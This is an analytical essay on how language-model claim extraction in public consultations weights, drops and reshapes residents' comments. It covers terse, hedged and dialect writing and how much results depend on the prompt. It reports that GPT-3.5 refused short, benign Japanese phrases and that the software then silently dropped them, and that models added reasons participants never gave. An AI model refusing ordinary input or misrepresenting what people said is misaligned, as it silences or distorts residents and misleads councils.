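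Averaged over the four themes, the silhouette score rose from 0.46 for spans to 0.59 for claims. For a single text, this would mean that its distance to its own cluster fell from 54% to 41% of its distance to the nearest other cluster. The Davies-Bouldin score improved very slightly, falling from 0.48 to 0.46. The two scores can improve by different amounts because silhouette counts every text equally, so large clusters dominate it, while Davies-Bouldin counts every cluster equally. A gain mainly in the large clusters would produce this pattern, and so could a change in the number of clusters.

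Lequeu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, judge the clusters. It received two pairs of texts, each drawn from a single cluster in one of two competing clusterings, and chose the more coherent pair. It made 100 such choices per theme, or 400 for each comparison.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Tie | Share preferring the second, by theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
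| Comments or spans | 54 | 336 (84%) | 10 | 77–90% |
| Spans or claims | 27 | 364 (91%) | 9 | 84–98% |
| Spans grouped directly or spans grouped by their claims | 26 | 361 (90%) | 13 | 87–95% |

The third comparison tested whether the 91% result arose only because claims are easier to read. The researchers grouped the claims, then replaced each claim with the span it came from, so the judge saw participants' own words in both pairs and only the grouping differed. The judge still preferred the grouping based on claims in 90% of cases. By this judge's standard, then, rewriting improved the grouping itself as well as its presentation.

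### Why better clusters may still contain style

The experiment does not show that removing style caused the improvement, because rewriting a span also adds context from the rest of the comment. In one example from Lequeu and colleagues, a participant who has just called for more aid adds, "The same goes for tax audits." That span alone doesn't include what should happen to tax audits. The claim adds the missing opinion, that tax control must be strengthened, to the text being embedded. If many spans depend on context like this, their claims would cluster better than the spans even if every participant wrote in the same style.

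The choice of embedding model makes this explanation more plausible. If the multilingual MiniLM model behaves like the one Malik and Awan tested, its embeddings contained little style to begin with, so rewriting had little to remove. But the evidence on MiniLM models is mixed, since the French rewrites in the Queneau experiment were closer together than the originals when embedded with all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

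Uniform wording can also raise the silhouette score while a style confound persists. Suppose that comments opposing the fare rise form two clusters, one formal and one informal. The average distance is 0.5 within each cluster and 1.0 between them, so the silhouette score is 0.5. The extractor then rewrites all the comments in similar sentences but leaves a trace of the original tone. The distances shrink to 0.2 within each cluster and 0.6 between them. The silhouette score rises to 0.67 because it measures only how distinct the clusters are, but people with the same opinion still appear as two themes.

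The claims in GDN-CC were more uniform than the spans. Spans averaged 143 characters when annotators later edited the claim and 203 when they accepted it unchanged, but the language models' claims averaged 178 characters in both groups. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of a text, was roughly half as high for the models' claims as for the spans. Some claims also included reasons that the participant hadn't given. If an extractor adds the same reason to many claims, that will also bring their embeddings closer together.

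However, the rewriting was not equally thorough for everyone. The smaller models were instructed to correct errors and add necessary context, but to copy any span that was already clear and well written. A fluent participant's claim could therefore stay in their own words, while a less fluent participant's claim would be mostly in the model's. This could leave some of the style confound in place even if every claim is in good French.

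The number and size of the clusters could explain part of the judge's preference. In a cluster of 40 spans, 20 about fares and 20 about timetables, two spans drawn at random will be about the same subject slightly less than half the time. If another clustering separates the two subjects, two spans from the same cluster will always be about the same subject. That split is an improvement, but the judge would also favour much finer ones, because its instructions were to prefer the group that was "more specific, more precise". A clustering with hundreds of tiny clusters could win nearly every comparison and still be useless to a council.

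Lequeu and colleagues don't report their HDBSCAN settings, the number and size of the clusters each kind of text produced, or how many texts HDBSCAN left ungrouped. Leaving out more of the texts that are hard to group would make the remaining clusters look more coherent. Any gain that came from differences in these factors would not carry over to Kouchou AI, where the operator sets the number of clusters. It is also unclear whether the claims they clustered included the annotators' corrections, which a live consultation tool would not have.

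The judge also couldn't detect when an opinion was split between clusters, because both texts in each pair came from the same cluster. If the formal and informal opponents of the fare rise are in separate clusters, any pair from either cluster will still look coherent. The judge may also have missed clusters that mixed opposing opinions. It was prompted to decide whether the texts dealt with the same subject using the same approach, and none of the examples in the prompt showed two people taking opposite sides, so it might have accepted "Raise bus fares" and "Don't raise bus fares" as a coherent pair.

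GDN-CC's length limits excluded many of the comments in which style probably matters most. The comment "dont put the bus up", at 19 characters, would have been too short, and the longest responses in the Hiroshima survey, at 3,000 characters, were five times the upper limit. The length limits and the removal of duplicates together excluded about a third of the original 355,000 comments.

Lequeu and colleagues don't break down the clustering results by writing style or social group. The averages could have improved because fluent participants' claims now cluster neatly, while claims from people who write in fragments or dialect are still separated from them. Matched pairs would show whether this happened.

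## Whose comments yield many claims, and whose yield none?

Clustering scores cover only the claims that the model extracted. On a map of claims, a resident whose comment yields three claims gets three dots, and one whose comment yields none doesn't appear. The number of claims extracted from a comment therefore acts like a voting weight, even in a consultation that isn't a vote.

The number of claims on a topic can affect policy. According to Nishio, Tokyo's earlier long-term strategies had no category for tourism, and the city created one after it received many opinions about tourism in a consultation that it analysed with Talk to the City. A few people who each made many points about tourism could produce as large a cluster as many people who each made one.

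### Yield as a weight

Suppose ten residents comment on a rise in bus fares. Four support it and write fluently, and each of their comments yields three claims. The other six oppose it and write tersely. Four of their comments yield one claim each, and two yield none.

| | Residents | Claims | Share of residents | Share of claims | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the rise | 4 | 12 | 40% | 75% | 50% |
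| Against the rise | 6 | 4 | 60% | 25% | 50% |

A group's share of the claims depends on how its average yield compares with everyone's:

share of claims = share of people × (group's average yield / overall average yield)

The ten residents produced 16 claims, an average of 1.6, so the supporters' share is 0.4 × 3 / 1.6 = 0.75.

Weighting each claim by 1 / y, where y is its author's yield, partly corrects the imbalance by making each person's claims add up to one. The supporters' 12 claims then count for four, as do the opponents' four claims, so each side has 50%. This still understates the opposition, because it leaves out the two opponents whose comments yielded no claims. An organiser who kept a record of them could at least report 40% for, 40% against and 20% with no claim extracted.

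Weighting also penalises people who raise several subjects. If one resident writes about fares, park lights and bins, each claim counts for a third, although that resident may care as much about the lights as a neighbour who wrote only about them. Counting the different people with a claim in each cluster avoids this, but the counts can then add up to more than the number of participants.

Both methods correct only the counts, after Kouchou AI has clustered all 16 claims with equal weight. If the operator asked for four clusters, the supporters' claims might fill three, each with its own label, while the opponents' claims share one.

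Some organisers would object that a consultation is for gathering arguments, not counting how many people make them. On that view, a comment that yields many claims does little harm, since a reader needs to see each argument only once. But a comment that yields none becomes a bigger problem, because any point that only its author made is lost.

### What the published averages hide

Several projects have published enough to calculate an average yield. Nishio (2024), in *TTTC*, gives figures for Japan's consultation on AI and copyright, and Lequeu and colleagues give them for the Grand Débat. For Tokyo, Nishio gives interim numbers for the Talk to the City analysis, and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *意見募集結果* covers formal public comments from early 2025.

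| Material | Divided up by | Input | Output | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and copyright | Talk to the City | 2,013 people | 5,957 claims | 2.96 |
| Grand Débat, sample | Annotators | 1,231 comments | 2,285 spans | 1.86 |
| Grand Débat, large corpus | A small fine-tuned model | 239,798 comments | 300,748 spans | 1.25 |
| Tokyo, interim analysis | Talk to the City | 11,622 opinions | 12,102 claims | 1.04 |
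| Tokyo, formal comments | The government | 261 submissions | 582 opinions | 2.23 |

The average for Japanese copyright campaigners is more than twice that for French taxpayers, but the two aren't directly comparable. The copyright figure is per person, and a person can send more than one comment, while the Grand Débat corpus excludes comments over 600 characters. The two Grand Débat averages also differ from each other for at least two reasons. Lequeu and colleagues spread their sample evenly across lengths, so it contains a larger proportion of long comments than the large corpus does, and a model replaced the annotators for the large corpus. The published totals don't show how much each difference contributed.

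The projects also define an item differently. A Grand Débat span covers one topic, but it can contain a proposal, an observation and a reason. The annotators also marked these smaller pieces and found 3,638 in the same 1,231 comments. That average of 2.96 per comment matches the copyright figure only by coincidence, but the definition of an item can change the average by more than one claim per comment.

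People who share a definition still apply it differently. When two annotators divided the same Grand Débat comment, their F1 agreement was 0.72 if spans only had to overlap by half and 0.42 if they had to match exactly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.75 against the annotators on the looser test, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

A second extraction can also split claims further. Nishio (2025), in *Regular Hearing AI Development*, describes using GPT-4o to extract 18,967 statements of problems from 9,688 proposals for Team Mirai's manifesto. Kouchou AI had no way to skip its own extraction step, so it processed these statements again and produced 21,348 claims. The note gives the number of statements entering this second round as 19,867, probably because two digits were transposed, so the increase was 7% or 13%, depending on which count is correct.

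An average can also obscure comments that yielded no claims. Tokyo's 1.04 could mean that about half the comments yielded two claims and the rest none. In the Grand Débat sample, the yield ranged from one to eleven, despite the 600-character limit. Nobody in that sample yielded zero claims, but annotators were allowed to skip comments they couldn't understand, so the people most likely to yield none may be missing from the data.

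Without a length limit, the number of claims per comment can vary much more. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a tool that extracts points from consultation responses and tests it on the consultation on the EU's Digital Fairness Act. It reports 4,325 responses, of which 94.1% were short texts typed into a web form and 5.9% included attachments, some several pages long. If each response with an attachment yielded 16 times as many claims as a short one, about 255 respondents would supply half the dots on the map.

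The Tokyo government's own count gave extra weight to people who made several points, because it counted every part of a submission that looked like an opinion. Language models therefore did not create this problem.

### Long comments and lists

A long comment can yield fewer claims than a short one. One resident in the Hiroshima AI Lab's trial explained at some length that disabled people have to dig through government websites to find out about support services, and suggested telling them about these services when they receive their disability certificate. Kouchou AI turned this into one claim. Another resident wrote a single sentence asking for better roads, better bridges, faster digitalisation of local government and more public tourist facilities. That sentence yielded two claims with the standard prompt and three with the staff's prompt.

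In these examples, a comment that listed many requests produced more dots than one that argued carefully for a single change. Fluent writers gain weight only if they raise more separate points or if the extractor treats their reasons as separate claims. None of the projects above has published the number of claims per comment by fluency or education, which would help show how often this happens.

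There is some evidence about length. In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) tested CommentNEPA, a program that extracts and organises public comments on American projects that need an environmental review. They compared its output with the passages that human experts had selected for official reports. Its recall, the share of the experts' sentences it also found, fell as documents got longer.

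Long submissions may lose a larger share of their points and still dominate the map. If recall is 90% for a letter with two points and 50% for one with 20, the program extracts an average of 1.8 claims from the first and 10 from the second. The fall in recall may also overstate the loss, because long letters repeat points, and a program that misses a point in one sentence can still find it in another.

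### Why one-point comments are easier to lose

An extractor could be equally good at finding every point, whoever wrote it, and still silence terse participants more often. If it finds each point with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a comment with k points yields nothing is

P(no claims) = (1 − r)ᵏ

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews of scientific papers, suggests how low r can be. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had an F1 of 0.707 for extracting claims, compared with 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Its precision was 0.889, so its F1 implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. The researchers still used it because the larger models cost more and have request limits.

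If a model has a 59% chance of extracting each point, a comment with one point has a 41% chance of yielding no claims, and a comment with three points has a 7% chance. If the model has a 90% chance of extracting each point, those figures fall to 10% and 0.1%. A better model therefore leaves far fewer participants without any claims, but those participants are even more likely to have made only one point.

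Real comments don't fit the formula exactly. A comment that is hard to read in one place is probably hard to read throughout, so the extractor is likely to miss its points together. Extractors may also miss more in rougher text than in comments by peer reviewers, who are practised writers. The operator sees only the extracted claims, most of them accurate, and gets no obvious sign that any participant is missing.

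### When a yield of zero is the aim

Operators often want some texts to yield nothing. One of the posts that the Hiroshima AI Lab collected from X was an advert for currency trading that quoted a headline about the election for governor. Kouchou AI's standard prompt turned the advert into the claim that three newcomers were competing. With the staff's prompt, which excluded adverts and news, the post yielded no claims. The lab says such exclusions are why the run produced only 3,570 claims from 4,924 posts, which means more than a quarter of the posts yielded nothing.

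The case for removing adverts is strong, since a map of opinions is more accurate without them. The staff also found the survey results easier to interpret after telling the model to leave out answers that strayed far from the question. But this kind of filter requires a judgement about what people meant. *Peerify* removes rhetorical questions and speculative statements, which makes sense when the aim is to check facts. In a consultation, the same rule could remove "Why are fares going up again?" and "not sure, but maybe this will hurt pensioners", both of which a council would probably want to hear.

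The Hiroshima AI Lab warns against arbitrarily selecting or altering residents' opinions, and recommends publishing the prompt and the name of the model. Outsiders could then read the instructions for extracting claims, but they would also need to see the comments that yielded no claims to find out whom the instructions excluded.

### Hesitant opinions

Research on summaries gives an indirect reason to worry about hesitant participants. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries systematically omit certain groups, from hallucination bias, where they misrepresent what people said. An extractor that systematically returned nothing for one group's comments would have inclusion bias.

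*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked for something similar in summaries of public opinion. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing life, and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen language models summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

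People who considered themselves a minority scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. In a control test with randomly chosen groups, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. The researchers suggest that self-described minorities express themselves with less confidence or clarity, often using phrases such as "I'm not sure", and that summaries overlook them as a result.

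They base that explanation on examples and didn't test it separately. The scoring model may also have trouble matching a vague opinion to any summary, even one that covers it. And a summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most of the detail, so including common views leaves less space for rare ones. An extractor that handles comments one at a time doesn't have this constraint. If the result carries over to extraction, hesitant wording is a more likely cause than an unusual view.

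### Short phrases, then and now

Nishio's 2024 log of running Talk to the City with GPT-3.5 is the most direct record of terse comments disappearing. The model refused short Japanese phrases such as "governing structure reform", and the software retried and then silently dropped them, while longer comments passed. Nobody had decided to filter these phrases out, and the finished map would not have shown that anyone had sent them.

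This result is dated because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The prompt was also still set up for a consultation on AI, so the model may have refused the phrases partly because they were off topic. The log is an example of how a pipeline can lose short comments, but it isn't evidence of how often current tools do.

The Hiroshima trial used GPT-4o, a newer model though no longer a recent one. The trial's published examples include two very short survey responses. From the first, "applying for bulky waste collection", the model extracted a claim with both the standard prompt and the staff's. The second was "I don't know". The model excluded it with the staff's prompt, but with the standard prompt it produced a claim that the question or situation was unclear and that more details were needed.

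## What does the model add or change when a comment is terse, unclear or in dialect?

To make a claim self-contained, the extractor has to supply whatever the participant left out. Sometimes the missing piece is in the consultation's question or the rest of the comment. If not, the extractor has to guess, and the guess becomes added content, meaning anything in a claim that the participant did not say. The tool then embeds the guess with the participant's own point and treats both as that person's opinion.

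### How a guess becomes an opinion

One participant in the Grand Débat wanted the state to tax the owners of cars with large engines, and gave no reason. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, a language model rewrote this as a call to tax them "to encourage the choice of less polluting vehicles". The added reason is a sensible guess, but the participant may have wanted richer people to pay more, since the Grand Débat followed the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a tax rise.

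Bayes' rule shows what a good guess depends on, even though a language model doesn't work through it explicitly:

P(reason | comment) ∝ P(comment | reason) × P(reason)

The left side is the probability that a participant had a certain reason, given what they wrote. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with that reason would write this comment. If the comment mentions exhaust fumes, this factor is much higher for pollution than for fairness. If the comment contains only the demand, the factor is about the same for every reason, so the extracted claim depends almost entirely on the prior probability the model assigns to each reason.

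Suppose 100 people send in that bare demand, 50 because of pollution, 30 because of fairness and 20 because the state needs money. An extractor that always adds the most likely reason will write 100 claims about pollution. That guess is right more often than any other would be, but it doubles the apparent support for the pollution argument and leaves the other two reasons out of the results.

The added reason can also move a claim on the map. In a hypothetical embedding with one number for taxing cars and one for fighting pollution, the bare demand is at (1, 0) and a claim only about pollution is at (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If the added reason moves the demand to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine rises to 0.6, which meets the cut-off in *When Models Disagree* for treating two texts as one concern.

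Some comments don't contain a demand. The survey answer "applying for bulky waste collection", from the Hiroshima trial, names a task without saying what is wrong with it, so if the extracted claim expresses an opinion about the task, the model has added it.

Some inferences are less risky. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a useful test for fact-checking, whether a group of readers would probably agree on what an unclear sentence means. Most readers would agree that the resident who found the park "pitch black" wants the lights repaired, but they would probably disagree about why someone wants to tax large cars.

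Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, checks whether the context settles the meaning of unclear references and ambiguous grammar. If it doesn't, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even if other parts are clear. In a consultation, ambiguous sentences would therefore produce no claims, rather than claims with added content. They tested Claimify on answers written by Microsoft's Copilot, which are far more explicit than most comments.

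### What annotators had to correct

Lequeu and colleagues seem to be the only researchers to have directly measured added content in this design. For the last quarter of their dataset, annotators had to work from the first claim a model produced, however poor it was. They edited 27% of these claims overall, ranging from 20% for GPT-4.1 to about 30% for two Llama models. The researchers then sorted 100 edited claims, 25 from each of four models, into four types of error.

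| Error | What the model does | Example | The annotator's correction | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-analysis | Adds analysis or a conclusion | Having fewer elected officials, with lower costs and benefits, would save a lot of public money | Removed the savings | 72% |
| Misformulation | Has the right content but phrases it unnaturally or adds an introduction | The claim begins by announcing that it is a clear and self-sufficient argument | Removed the introduction | 13% |
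| Miscomprehension | Gets the opinion wrong or omits something important | Europe needs an open-source browser, search engine and email service | Restored the demand that all European universities take part | 12% |
| Over-specificity | Includes unimportant details or material from elsewhere in the comment | The state should respect a referendum instead of giving in to protesters | Removed the protesters | 3% |

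Over-analysis was the main error even though the researchers had told the models to leave out any information that wasn't in the span. Other parts of the prompt may have worked against that instruction. The researchers asked for the "argument" underlying each span, and listed the span's statements, arguments and solutions under separate headings. A span that only makes a demand leaves two of those headings empty, which may have encouraged the models to fill them.

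The errors are not broken down by how well participants wrote, so span length is the best available clue. The claims that annotators edited came from shorter spans on average. The models had expanded these spans, and the annotators cut the claims from an average of 178 characters to 120. In 40% of cases, the corrected claim was part of the model's claim. This fits the idea that models add more to terse comments, but a short span can also be clear and well written.

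Lequeu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 9B, by training it further on the corrected claims. They checked 100 of the claims it produced for the same errors. For comparison, the first column below shows each type's share of the errors multiplied by 27%, the share of claims that annotators edited.

| Error | Four general-purpose models | Fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-analysis | 19% of claims | 2% of claims |
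| Misformulation | 3% | 3% |
| Miscomprehension | 3% | 12% |
| Over-specificity | 1% | 3% |

Lequeu and colleagues report a 19% over-analysis rate for GPT-4.1, but their other figures imply about 15% for GPT-4.1 and 19% for the four models together. On either figure, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the problem. Some of the improvement may have come from the prompt, because the fine-tuned model's instructions didn't ask for an argument.

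Miscomprehension seems to have become more common. Most of these errors were oversimplifications, which remove part of an opinion without adding anything false. For example, one participant wanted collection centres where people could donate clothes, childcare items and toys for sick or fostered children. A general-purpose model kept the list and added that the centres would provide "concrete and targeted assistance". The fine-tuned model dropped the list and added nothing.

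The rise from 3% to 12% is only a rough estimate, because the researchers checked the fine-tuned model's claims themselves, while the 3% figure depends on what annotators chose to edit. Annotators may have overlooked omissions, which are harder to notice than additions.

Lequeu and colleagues consider oversimplification less harmful to democracy than invented reasons. They are probably right about terse participants, since a five-word comment contains little to leave out. But someone who carefully explained a detailed proposal might disagree. Fine-tuning may therefore shift some of the harm from people who write too little to people who write a lot.

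### When the comment is in dialect

If the model misreads the grammar of a comment in dialect, the extracted claim can lose part of what the participant meant, even when the comment expressed it fully. Nobody appears to have tested claim extraction on such comments. The closest experiments are on African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak.

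Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, had models rewrite African American English texts in mainstream English and vice versa. Rewriting into mainstream English is close to what an extractor does. The models had more difficulty interpreting and producing African American English than mainstream English. For example, a speaker of the dialect rewrote "Since Red gone" as "Since Red is gone", but both ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote "Since Red left". The models' wording rules out other explanations, such as that Red died.

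A similar error could easily occur in a consultation. "Since the 14 gone, my mum stuck indoors" probably means that the council has withdrawn the number 14 bus. If the model changed the opening to "Since the 14 left", it would sound as if she had missed the bus.

Newer models still respond differently to African American English and standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English and back. It then asked six open-weight models whether the tweets were positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the influence of translation errors, it looked separately at tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers and received the same label as the original. Four of the models still gave the standard English version of these tweets a different label 13 to 21% of the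 time, and the other two did so 42% and 48% of the time.

Those two models also often labelled the two versions in African American English differently, so they may simply be inconsistent. Sentiment also differs from opinion, since a person can oppose a fare rise in a cheerful tone. But an extractor has to judge tone to understand a comment like "Lovely, another fare rise", and these results suggest that its judgement could depend on the dialect.

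The "correcting" in the paper's title refers to another test, which measured how predictable different continuations of a tweet were to the models. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", "I'm going to stay in my room" was more predictable than "Imma stay in my room" for five of the six. Across the dataset, standard English was more predictable for all six, even when the tweet had begun in African American English. When the researchers had the models choose a continuation explicitly, however, Gemma 3 picked the matching dialect 63% of the time.

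If the operator wants claims in standard English, this preference does harm only when the model changes the meaning along with the grammar. The strongest trigger was negative concord, where several negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". An extractor that took "We don't need no fare rise" literally could turn opposition into support. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests whether models can detect this and four other grammatical features, and treats detection as a precondition for handling the dialect appropriately.

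Other researchers have measured comprehension more directly, with questions that have a correct answer. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite questions from three benchmarks in six dialects, and gave them to Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. On one benchmark, BoolQ, accuracy on questions that each model had answered correctly in standard English fell by 5 to 14 percentage points in African American English and by 8 to 17 in Singaporean English.

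Those figures exaggerate the loss because they cover only questions that a model got right in standard English, where accuracy can only fall. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Gemma 2B lost 16 points in African American English by this measure. But its accuracy on all the rewritten questions was 34%, the same as in standard English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. On all questions, GPT-4o mini lost only about 1 to 2 points in African American English on each benchmark.

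Pan and colleagues also applied grammatical rules one at a time. Much of the loss came from three features:

- "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a bus every hour"
- no "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "That bus a lifeline"
- "y'all"

On the questions where one of these features could occur, that feature accounted for at least 45% of the total loss, and for 64 to 85% in the American dialects. Leaving out "the" rarely made a difference, so clipped notes such as "repair lights in park" may cause fewer problems than unfamiliar grammar, at least when nothing important is missing.

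Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, tested seven models and found larger gaps. When questions were in African American English, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85% to 71% on social science and from 80% to 69% on the humanities, but only from 64% to 62% on logical and symbolic puzzles. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and a check found that about 94% kept their meaning, so changes in meaning could account for a few points of the difference.

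All seven models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in African American English. If extractors do the same, the claims they write for the two groups could differ in style even when no dialect grammar remains.

Part of the preference for standard English may come from training. Developers often train chat models using reward models, which score possible replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models and found that their accuracy in predicting people's preferences was 4 percentage points lower, on average, in African American English. All 17 also scored standard English higher than dialect versions produced by software. With texts that people had written, however, 11 of the 17 gave the dialect version a higher average score. Unnatural machine-made dialect may therefore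 explain much of the penalty, and the same doubt applies to the question-answering experiments. Pan and colleagues argue the opposite about their own experiments, because other researchers found larger losses with dialect written by people.

The task most like reading a consultation comment is stance detection, deciding whether a text is for or against something. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five models on tweets and on posts from a debating website. They write in the abstract that models associate African American English with opposition to Donald Trump. In the detailed results, the association is weak and appears in only one model, on a dataset with just 339 tweets in the dialect.

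Simple writing had a clearer effect on some topics. Most models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the post was easy to read, by as much as 40 percentage points with Mistral 7B. An extractor with that weakness could miss many plainly worded objections to a fare rise. But only 29% of the 626 posts on marijuana were against it. If those posts were as readable as the rest of the collection, only about 20 of them were easy to read, so the estimate is uncertain. On abortion, readability made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 was the most recent commercial model in the test, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones.

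### When the participant is writing in a second language

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied which aspects of fluency matter. They had a language model translate Chinese prompts into English at different levels of organisation, vocabulary, grammar and other skills, then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models. The tasks included writing arguments and summaries, but not extracting claims.

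The responses rarely repeated the prompts' spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to mirror poor organisation and limited vocabulary. An extractor that behaved this way would write grammatical sentences whose word choice still reflected the participant's style. That could affect clustering, because the small embedding model that Malik and Awan tested relied mainly on which words a text contained.

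Less fluent prompts also received worse responses. Each extra point on one aspect of fluency, scored from 1 to 4, went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest to the highest score on one aspect would therefore correspond to an increase of 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Some of the difference associated with fluency isn't about style, because one of the most influential aspects, content, includes how fully the prompt develops its ideas.

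Kouchou AI usually works with Japanese comments, and there is less evidence for Japanese. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated non-native writing lower than native writing, as native speakers did, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Both the models and the native speakers gave their harshest ratings for fluency. This shows that the models are sensitive to non-native Japanese, but an extractor doesn't grade comments, so it doesn't show that they would write worse claims from it.

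### When style carries part of the opinion

Claim extraction drops some content deliberately. In an example that Lequeu and colleagues wrote for judging claims, a participant can't understand how anyone can be so out of touch with reality, and then demands a cut in the president's salary, in capitals and with two exclamation marks. They prefer the claim "The president's salary must be lowered" to one that adds that this would limit public spending. The preferred claim states the demand correctly but drops the anger, which is the only clue to the participant's motive.

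One could argue that anger is a matter of style and that extraction should remove it, so that angry and calm opponents of the president's salary are grouped together. Lequeu and colleagues share that aim, but warn that standardising the writing can discard sentiment, nuance and a contributor's "voice".

The reply is convincing for capitals and exclamation marks, but less so for hedging. If the model rewrites "not sure, but maybe this will hurt pensioners" as "The fare rise will hurt pensioners", it turns a possibility into a certainty, and a reader of the map would not know that the participant had doubts.

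Keeping the hedge is also risky, because later steps might give a hesitant claim less weight. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), language models acted as peer reviewers and compared rewrites that differed in confidence and in how native the English sounded. At the same level of confidence, the models mostly showed no significant preference for native English. But every model preferred confident non-native writing to hesitant native writing, four of them significantly. If the same holds for the model that labels clusters, expressing doubt could disadvantage a participant more than poor grammar.

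Extraction can also easily lose personal experience. One participant in the Grand Débat complained that speed limits change too often, and listed the limits along three kilometres of road near home: 70, 90, 70, 90, 80, 70 and 50. Lequeu and colleagues told the models to prioritise proposals and to include supporting material only if it seemed relevant. "Speed limits should change less often" would follow those instructions, but it would omit the one detail that a roads department could check, and readers could no longer tell that the participant was describing something they had seen.

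A dialect's grammar can carry meaning. In African American English, "The 14 be late" means that the bus is regularly late. An extractor that treated "be" as a mistake for "is" would turn a complaint about the service into a remark about one bus. It could avoid this by writing "The 14 is often late."

Sometimes there is no such solution. Deas and colleagues cite research showing that African American speakers discussing race-related issues may use the dialect's grammar to emphasise race without mentioning it. For example, a resident of a mostly Black neighbourhood might write, "They be cutting our bus. Ain't nobody cutting theirs."

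"The council should stop cutting the 14" leaves out the comparison, which may be the main point. "The council cuts some neighbourhoods' buses and not others'" includes the comparison but not the suggestion that race is a factor. "The council cuts buses in Black neighbourhoods" turns that suggestion into an explicit accusation, which the resident chose not to make. Each claim changes the opinion, because the resident expressed part of it through the choice of dialect.

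The four annotators who worked with Deas and colleagues all spoke African American English and were familiar with mainstream English, yet they decided that some texts had no mainstream counterpart. The researchers removed these texts from the dataset. The published totals suggest that there were about 26 of them among 372.

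## How much do the claims depend on the prompt and the model?

The extracted claims depend on the prompt as well as the comment, so two operators can get different claims from the same comments. The Hiroshima AI Lab's trial of Kouchou AI shows this, because staff ran the same comments through the tool with its standard prompt and with their own prompts.

### The same comments with two prompts

The lab ran Kouchou AI with GPT-4o on posts about the election for governor and on the survey about digital technology, and each run took about 15 minutes. 江盛 and colleagues don't say which prompt produced their totals of 3,570 and 3,179 claims, so we can't tell from the totals how much the prompt affects the number of claims. They do publish several comments with the results from both prompts.

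| Comment | Standard prompt | Staff's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Applying for bulky waste collection" | Information about applying is necessary | Digitise the application and make it simple |
| "I don't know" | The question or situation is unclear, so more details are necessary | No claim |
| One sentence on roads, bridges, digitalisation and tourist facilities | (1) Roads, bridges and digitalisation; (2) tourist facilities | (1) Roads and bridges; (2) digitalisation; (3) tourist facilities |
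| A long comment on support services for disabled people | Improve how disabled people find out about services | Give people a website or app listing the services when they receive their disability certificate |
| A headline quoting the new governor about her time in Toyama | Experience in Toyama seems to influence the person today | No claim |

The resident who wrote about bulky waste named only a task. In the prompt, staff explained that the survey was collecting examples of digitalisation that had made life easier or that people hoped to see in future. The resident could equally have meant that they wanted to apply online or that applying online was already convenient. GPT-4o interpreted the comment as a wish, which is sensible given the prompt but may have turned a compliment into a demand.

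The standard prompt gave GPT-4o no information about the survey. Chatbots often reply to a few words without context with a request for more detail. GPT-4o's claim that information is necessary may be such a request, worded as the resident's opinion, rather than a guess about what the resident thinks. The claim it wrote from "I don't know" reads even more like a chatbot's reply.

Either way, the resident who mentioned bulky waste gets one dot on the map. That dot is probably near requests for clearer information with the standard prompt, and near demands for online services with the staff's prompt. If 100 residents had each just named a procedure, the standard prompt could have produced 100 requests for clearer information, and the staff's prompt could have produced 100 demands for online services.

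Leaving out "I don't know" answers seems right, since a cluster of residents who apparently found the survey confusing would mislead readers. But omitting these answers also changes what the percentages mean. If 300 out of 3,000 people don't know what they want, a map of everyone else's claims makes the public look more decided than it is.

The prompt changes both the weight and the position of the sentence about roads. With the standard prompt, digitalisation shares an embedding with roads and bridges, so the claim could easily land among others about infrastructure. The resident's support for digitalisation, the subject of the survey, would then be hard to see. The staff's prompt gives digitalisation its own dot, so the resident has three dots instead of two.

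That result is odd, because the staff preferred one claim per response. But they also asked for claims that show at a glance which area of life they concern, which a claim about both bridges and digitalisation can't easily do. That request may have outweighed the preference, though someone who read only the prompt could not have known which of the two the model would follow.

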